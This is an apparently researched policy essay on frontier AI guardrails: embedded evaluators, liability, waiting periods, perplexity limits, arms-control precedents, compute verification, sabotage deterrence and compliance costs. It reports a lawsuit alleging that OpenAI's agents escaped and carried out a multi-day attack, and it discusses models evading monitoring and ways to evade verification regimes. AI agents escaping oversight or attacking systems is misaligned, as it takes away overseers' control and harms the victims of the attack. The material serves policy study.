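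In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer have embedded evaluators, who stay at the company rather than visit as auditors do, and he immediately committed Anthropic to having them. He wrote that the evaluators had begun work by the end of November. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its internal risk teams'. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

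One example of such access is METR's outside assessment in October of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it shows. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

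Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. There is decent evidence that this helps. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from examiners. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew just as fast and made as much profit.

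But examiners who find a problem don't always get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review that April. They acted too slowly even though they had legal authority over the bank. METR's staff at Anthropic have no such authority. Anthropic can edit what they publish, and no law would stop it from asking them to leave. Embedding gives outsiders better information, so it would be most useful combined with a regulator that can act on what they find.

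### Approval and liability

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department. All three would set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and could let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

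China already has a form of approval before release. Companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. The standard tests concentrate on political and other forbidden content, so the system is poor evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, but it shows that a country can require approval and still produce models about three months behind the American ones. Approval before release would also not prevent harm from a model that its developer is still testing.

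Liability does not require anyone to judge in advance which models are dangerous, because courts rule after harm has occurred. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, wants to keep existing liability, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. He thinks obeying a safety law should not protect the company from liability.

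California is testing what laws far older than SB 53 can do. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and later served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. Boone quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. That may well be true, but an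 American appeals court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care in the T. J. Hooper case of 1932, which concerned tugboats without radios.

Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, a tenth of what would give it the right incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a disaster that would kill everyone, leaving nobody to sue. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but, for similar reasons, insufficient, and Amodei also wants regulation on top of it.

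### A wait before the next model

The guardrails so far can delay a particular model, but apart from the SAFE AI draft none aims to slow progress as such. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for laws that would. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
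2. A government agency, or testers it licenses, examines the models and can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators check that safety practices work as described.
4. Developers wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

For the fourth, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. How much the wait would slow a developer's research depends on how much each new model speeds it up. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 120 days and has to use the previous one during the wait.

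| Wait | Research lost if the new model makes work 20% faster | If it makes work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 6% |
| 60 days | 8% | 25% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A 90-day wait before a new model can be used in AI research slows that research little while AI adds little to it, but a good deal once self-improvement takes off, which is when supporters of pacing most want to slow it. The wait sets no upper limit, however. After 90 days, developers can use the new model in research, and the cycle continues only a bit more slowly. The main benefit may be that people have time to find a model's faults before it is used to develop its successor.

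A developer could evade the rule through a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. Someone would also have to decide whether a model that repairs faulty training code is doing security work or capability research. An embedded evaluator could look into such questions, unlike an official reading quarterly reports. No developer has produced evidence yet, since Anthropic announced its trial only on 30 November.

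The fifth principle goes further and would block models that become dangerous faster than they become safe. In September Amodei had considered both this and limiting the compute that companies spend on capability research as ways to pace the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he now prefers blocking dangerous models because it rewards developers for improving safety. His choice makes the agency's job harder, though, because an inspector can count chips more easily than judge safety. Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a federal law would normally still need Trump's signature. Amodei therefore intends his principles for state and foreign laws too, and he wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

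### Limits measured by perplexity

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI suggests measuring this with perplexity, which Pachocki had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a perplexity of about 2.8. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 1.04 for the better one.

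Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's codebase that was kept out of training. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If these are natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

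Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while models outgrew many ordinary tests. It also revealed an acceleration that outsiders had not been able to see. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a developer would cross Pachocki's window in seven weeks instead of eleven months, so developers would have to agree quickly on a limit and on how to measure it.

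Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures and three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool, but it covers only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

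Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to cheat. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, with almost no downside for itself. His third objection, the most serious for safety, is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

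Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the word is split into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, though the prediction is equally good. Developers could easily avoid this problem by measuring the loss per character on a shared text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that comparing successive models from one company would be useful even before anyone solves the problem.

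Perplexity is harder to connect with Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting AI "relative to people". *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 beat people at guessing the next token in ordinary text. Models passed humans on this scale years ago, and no score on it marks the point where a model becomes better than people at research or hacking. Developers would therefore have to base their limits on what earlier models could do.

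There is still no one to enforce the proposal. Altman has suggested using the White House Accord, under which companies agreed to develop common standards, but the accord is voluntary. Competitors who agree to hold back may also break competition law, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need the government's support for legal reasons.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure but also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's waiting period. Developers would find it harder to manipulate four measures than one, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

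## Agreements between states: past cases and whether AI limits could be checked

A government that limits its own developers will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. States have faced this problem with other dangerous technologies and have sometimes solved it. The table compares five agreements by what outsiders could observe and what a party could gain by cheating. Four are treaties, and the fifth, the Asilomar guidelines, came from biologists trying to regulate their own work.

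| Agreement | What it limited | What outsiders could observe | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout and explosions, from abroad | Little, since underground tests stayed legal |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons | Almost nothing without entering laboratories | A weapon that rivals had given up |
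| Asilomar guidelines (1975) | Risky experiments with spliced genes | Published results | A head start on other laboratories |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Gases that destroy the ozone layer | Factories, trade and the air itself | Modest profits |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles, bases and factories, with inspectors | A military advantage |

### Limits that others could check

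The negotiators of the 1963 treaty first tried to ban all nuclear tests. But seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans asked to inspect suspicious sites seven times a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections, and the two sides settled for banning the tests that each could detect from abroad. They largely kept to the treaty, and fallout declined. But both superpowers continued testing underground and carried out more nuclear tests after signing the treaty than before. France and China never signed, and both tested in the air after 1963, China until 1980. An AI agreement that limited large training runs because they are easy to detect might likewise push developers into other ways of improving their models.

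The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each had inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other country. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the legal SS-25. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a closed canister and tell which missile it held, without learning how the warheads worked.

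Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The American government says that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might have missed the missile even if inspections had continued, because they had access only to particular sites.

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members later paid poor ones to switch. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty covers. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although governments had declared almost no production.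 Within a year they had traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

AI also has few key suppliers, and members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders. But frontier AI has no harmless substitute, and a secret CFC factory never threatened another country's survival. A state that expects superintelligence to be decisive has far more to gain from cheating than one that secretly made CFCs.

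### Limits that depended on trust

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, and none has used its right to withdraw on three months' notice. But the treaty provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in a supposedly civilian drug organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992.

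Diplomats spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of its drug companies. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States. AI developers also have secrets that inspectors might expose. As in biology, the same AI laboratory can do both civilian and dangerous work, and a rival state can never be sure from outside which kind the laboratory is doing.

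The Asilomar guidelines worked better, though the stakes were lower. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of funding, so most American researchers had a strong reason to comply. But in 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. Nobody was hurt, and the team destroyed the material. Meanwhile, Soviet weapons scientists were secretly adopting the new methods. Professional norms can hold back researchers who share a funder and a reputation, but they are less likely to hold back an AI developer with its own money or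 a foreign army.

### Whether *The Day After* changed Reagan's mind

Tristan Harris hopes that people can see an AI disaster coming and act before it happens, as he thinks Reagan did after watching *The Day After*. About 100 million people watched the film on 20 November 1983, according to the Arms Control Today article *The Day After*. Reagan had seen it at Camp David six weeks earlier. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, he called it "very effective", wrote that it "left me greatly depressed", and said that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. By the week of the broadcast, in another entry that Gizmodo quotes, he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda that his administration would take over for its own message.

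Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the film and other events of that autumn with a "stark reversal" in Reagan's policy. The political scientist Beth Fischer made a similar argument, contrasting a hostile speech by an American official on 31 October with a conciliatory one by Reagan on 16 January. But she also counted among the causes the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner, a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war and a NATO exercise that led the Soviets to put some aircraft on alert. With so many shocks in a few months, nobody can isolate the film's effect. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* argues that there was no reversal, because Reagan had long intended to rebuild American strength and then negotiate.

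The order of events also weakens Tristan Harris's account, because Reagan was already calling for cuts in nuclear weapons before he saw the film. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes how he proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe in November 1981, at a time of strong antinuclear feeling. That proposal grew into the INF Treaty. In March 1983, according to Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Reagan called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons in the same speech in which he called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

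*Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) gives most credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. In Leffler's account, Reagan mattered because he had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and was good at winning Gorbachev's trust. Reagan was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America", and he tried to reassure them, a rare case of a leader noticing the security dilemma and acting on it. The film may have strengthened his convictions, but the treaty came four years later and needed a willing partner in Moscow. A frightening film about AI could help in the same way if the leaders who saw it already had doubts about the race.

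The timing of talks also matters. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that the Soviets would not discuss limits on their arsenal until they had caught up. He thinks China has reason to negotiate while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to an American attack. But China could, like the Soviets, refuse a freeze that would preserve its disadvantage. A common ceiling on capabilities might suit China better, since it could catch up to the ceiling, though the United States would like that less than a freeze for the same reason.

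### How many chips a training run needs

An AI agreement could limit chips, training runs, finished models or research. Most proposals start with chips because they are the easiest to count. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive that could be stolen, and an algorithm may be an idea that a researcher can explain in one conversation. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the neutron detector for telling a dangerous model from a safe one.

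Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so a violator would need about 32,000 chips to complete a run of that size in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly what 37,000 American homes use on average.

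Those figures fit Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. A chip from its newer Blackwell generation does about 10^15 useful operations a second in the same kind of arithmetic and needs about 2 kilowatts. The same run would take about 13,000 of these chips and 26 megawatts. If the developer can use less precise arithmetic at twice the speed, both figures halve.

Better algorithms reduce the numbers further. The next table assumes that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two thirds each year, close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models. Every training run in the table lasts 90 days.

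| Years of better algorithms | H100 chips | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 1 | 10,700 | 15 MW | 4,300 | 8.6 MW |
| 2 | 3,600 | 5 MW | 1,400 | 2.9 MW |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 480 | 1 MW |

A violator can also use fewer chips and train for longer. The original run would take about 230 days on 5,000 Blackwell chips, which would draw 10 megawatts. So a treaty's limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

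A lower limit on the computation used to train AI leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is harder to check because a violator needs less hardware to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed limits. Some would ban training above 10^27 operations, which takes about 320,000 H100s in 90 days. The strictest, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would set the limit at 10^24, which takes 320 H100s in the same time.

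### Finding the chips

A chip register would record every AI chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. This is practical because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could then check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. But IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes clear that a chip in the right place may still be used by the wrong people or for forbidden work. A full register would also require China to open its own chip factories to inspection.

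A register that starts now would miss the chips already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. A million H100s in one place could do 10^26 operations in three days. They would be hard to hide there because they would need more than a gigawatt of power, but a violator needs only a small share of them. The number of untraced chips will keep growing until a register exists, which is a good reason to build one before anyone has agreed on a limit.

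Satellites can help find the rest. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. At about one megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At a tenth of a megawatt, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. Sites this small are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

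These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, although the upper end would be difficult. The Blackwell run above, equivalent to 32,000 H100s, falls within that range. Intelligence agencies can probably find more than independent researchers can, but how much more is secret.

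A violator could also spread a training run over several small sites connected by the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty with exempting small clusters from monitoring. Training across distant sites is slower, but researchers are getting better at it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Most monitored chips would be doing permitted work, such as running chatbots. To check this, inspectors could ask a developer to declare each job and save copies of the model at intervals during training. They would then rerun a random sample of the intervals between copies on a separate computer and compare the results. If 5% of the intervals are false, rerunning 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to 45%. If the training were divided into 10,000 intervals,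 rerunning 60 would take 0.6% of the original computing.

Rerunning shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done something else. Inspectors therefore also need to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done, using measurements of power or network traffic. This requires a good estimate of the chips' efficiency. If the 32,000 H100s in the example run at 40% of their theoretical top speed but the owner claims 35%, inspectors who accept that figure would miss an eighth of the work. That is 1.25 × 10^25 operations every 90 days, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

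*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could back each other up, three that use technology and three that rely on people. The next table draws on the paper's assessment and on later work.

| Approach | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Need research before they can cover the largest runs | Anything the chip processes, if someone has built in a back door |
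| Devices that record traffic between chips | Designs exist, but few tests | Models, data and code |
| Power sensors, with reruns of declared work | Sensors are simple, the analysis is not | The timing and scale of projects, and the material for reruns |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Could start now | Whatever employees know |
| Interviews with staff | Could start now | Whatever employees let slip |
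| National intelligence | Already in use | Everything a spy can find |

Chips with built-in security features can sign a record of what they have done. But as of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described these features as limited to single chips, while a frontier training run needs thousands. The device for recording network traffic in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) was only a schematic design as of June. Research on power measurement is a little more concrete, since *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current in Nvidia H200 chips, some of which were secretly training a model while supposedly serving users.

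Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical approaches until engineers have made substantial progress. The approaches that rely on people are ready, but they depend on someone who knows about a violation being willing to talk. Biopreparat kept its work secret for about fifteen years despite a large staff, and a defector eventually exposed much of it. AI researchers in California can change jobs and speak to reporters, while those in China would take a greater risk. Whistleblowing may therefore reveal more about American violations than about Chinese ones.

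Even states that want to comply with an agreement have secrets to protect from inspectors. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's weaknesses. An inspector with access to a training cluster might steal the model or learn where to attack the building. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector that gave them the one fact they needed and revealed little else. An AI equivalent would be a small data centre, built and guarded by both sides, that reruns declared work and reports only whether the results match. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had not tampered with the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that such a system could be ready within a few years if governments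 make a serious effort. It is much less optimistic about verifying limits on AI in weapons, which armies will not want to show to rivals.

A few years may be too long if forecasts like Christiano's are right. The draft treaty addresses this by requiring any chips that inspectors can't check to be switched off, with continued checks that they stay off. A total halt is easier to verify than a slowdown because a power meter is enough. But *The Closing Window* (2026) calls a halt a last resort, since it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. Unlike missiles cut up under the INF Treaty, the chips could also be used again. A state with 320,000 idle H100s could do 10^26 operations within nine days of turning them back on.

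Limits on research are even harder to check. For example, counting chips can't show whether a developer is keeping to Amodei's proposed waiting period. A developer could use classifiers to screen requests for forbidden research. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), adding such a screen would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that it covers everything would be very hard. Embedded evaluators could help inside American companies, but the Chinese government would have to believe their reports.

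The American and Chinese governments could work on these methods before they agree on any limits. The Institute for Progress recommends using the new US-China dialogue for this. However, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that mistrust over access and verification could obstruct the dialogue.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way for states to restrain rivals without relying on their promises. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build superintelligence, others can sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. An attacker could begin with espionage and covert tampering, then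 move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree in advance on what each of these steps means, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. They also want to keep AI chips away from rogue governments and extremists, and to use inspections to reassure rivals. They model this on how the superpowers maintained nuclear deterrence, including a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable.

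States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Iran recovered from the cyberattacks, and America and Israel went to war with it in 2026. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a project, but not that it settles a conflict. The delay may still be valuable if safety researchers use the time well.

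Sabotage also requires much of the same knowledge as checking compliance with a treaty. The attacker has to find the rival's project and judge how close it is to superintelligence, which is difficult if progress comes from algorithms or from a hidden site. Destroying a data centre achieves little if the owner has a copy of the model elsewhere. The warning signs are also less clear than a missile launch. If two states each had an independent 2% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other was about to reach superintelligence, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 33%.

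Under MAIM, a false alarm could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* suggests the conflict could escalate as far as nuclear war, particularly if the two sides have different beliefs about when an attack is likely. Ferguson thinks the obvious pre-emptive move for China would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, which would give it the chips it lacks. To police rivals, states might also build AI systems that strongly favour their own side, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. MAIM would probably also be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms make dangerous projects smaller.

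Defenders of MAIM can answer that an unrestrained race also risks war, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts this. The temptation to strike first exists with or without a published doctrine, so agreeing on warning signs and lines of communication would reduce an existing danger. But threatening data centres gives their owners a reason to disperse and hide them, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

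## What guardrails cost, and whom they favour

A limit that inspectors can check may still cost more than it is worth. Estimates of the cost differ widely, mostly because people disagree about how many companies a rule will affect.

### The price of compliance

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the compliance costs for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software that ranks job applicants. The supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. That July, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put the Act's total cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's figures, replied that Mueller had applied the heaviest costs to far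 too many systems. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and many suppliers already did part of what the Act would require.

Both estimates came before ChatGPT and before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of frontier rules. In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. That figure is also a poor guide, because those rules would have covered more than 52,000 businesses, while the main duties in SB 53 apply to only a handful.

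Scott Alexander guessed that testing under the frontier laws adds about 1% to training costs, including staff and delay. Compliance can also take up a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If it requires 50 people who each cost $500,000 a year, the total of $25 million is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that has just passed California's $500 million threshold.

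A sharp threshold can discourage growth. French companies take on extra labour-law duties when they reach 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to respond to new demand by innovating, and estimated that the rules cut French innovation by about 5.4%. An AI developer whose revenue doubles every year would be very unlikely to stay small to save $25 million, but one that grows slowly might.

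### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups and apps

The best evidence that technology rules slow innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared European start-ups with American ones before and after that date. Relative to America, the number of weekly venture deals in Europe fell by 17.6% after the law took effect, and the amount raised in the average deal fell by 39.6%.

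Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that launches fell by half. Since nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, fewer launches meant fewer successes. Their model of the market implies that consumers' benefit from apps will be about a third lower in the long run.

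These are big effects. The investment study is persuasive about the first few months because it has an American comparison group, though investors may have just postponed some deals. The app study is weaker on cause because Google's store serves both Europeans and everyone else, so no group of apps was clearly unaffected. Neither study measured what the extra privacy was worth.

The results don't carry over well to laws like SB 53. GDPR applied to almost every business that handled Europeans' personal data, including a single person with a flashlight app, and it restricted data that many of them depended on. A frontier law doesn't regulate the app maker. But thousands of start-ups build their products on a few companies' models, so a rule that delays a new model also delays everyone waiting to use it. This indirect effect should be close to zero for reporting duties, but for a limit on the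 speed of development it could be larger than the direct cost.

Investors also have a lot at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and ties roughly 40% of the stock market to it. If a slowdown made the bet look bad, it could hurt pension funds and lenders outside the industry. Investors reacted calmly to Anthropic's six-week delay, but they haven't yet faced a long one.

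### What a year's delay costs

Amodei argues for pacing, but in the same essay he gives a personal reason for speed. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people will die because of any delay.

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths. A one-year delay would then mean 31 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.38 percentage points (31 million divided by 8.2 billion). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

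| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent half of all deaths, and a catastrophe kills everyone | 0.38 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.76 |
| A catastrophe kills one person in ten | 3.8 |
| Existing models deliver two thirds of the benefit on time anyway | 0.13 |
| Count years of life: 15 for each death prevented, 40 for each person killed in a catastrophe | 0.14 |

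How much delay to accept depends most on how severe the catastrophe would be. Someone who expects expensive cyberattacks, not mass death, should accept very little. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so anyone who gives those people much weight will accept a year's delay for even a tiny cut in risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something. This is a strong argument against waiting for decades, but a much weaker one against waiting for a year. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would be justified if it cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points.

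Guardrails that delay AI also cost people income. If AI raised economic growth from 3% to 6% a year, starting a year late would leave incomes about 2.8% lower from then on. For an American who earns $60,000, that is about $1,700 a year, or $67,000 over 40 years at today's income. American agencies value safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death they prevent. At that rate, avoiding a 0.5% chance of dying is worth about $67,000. Economists disagree about how much weight to give lost income because it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which Jones (2024) examines in *The AI Dilemma*.

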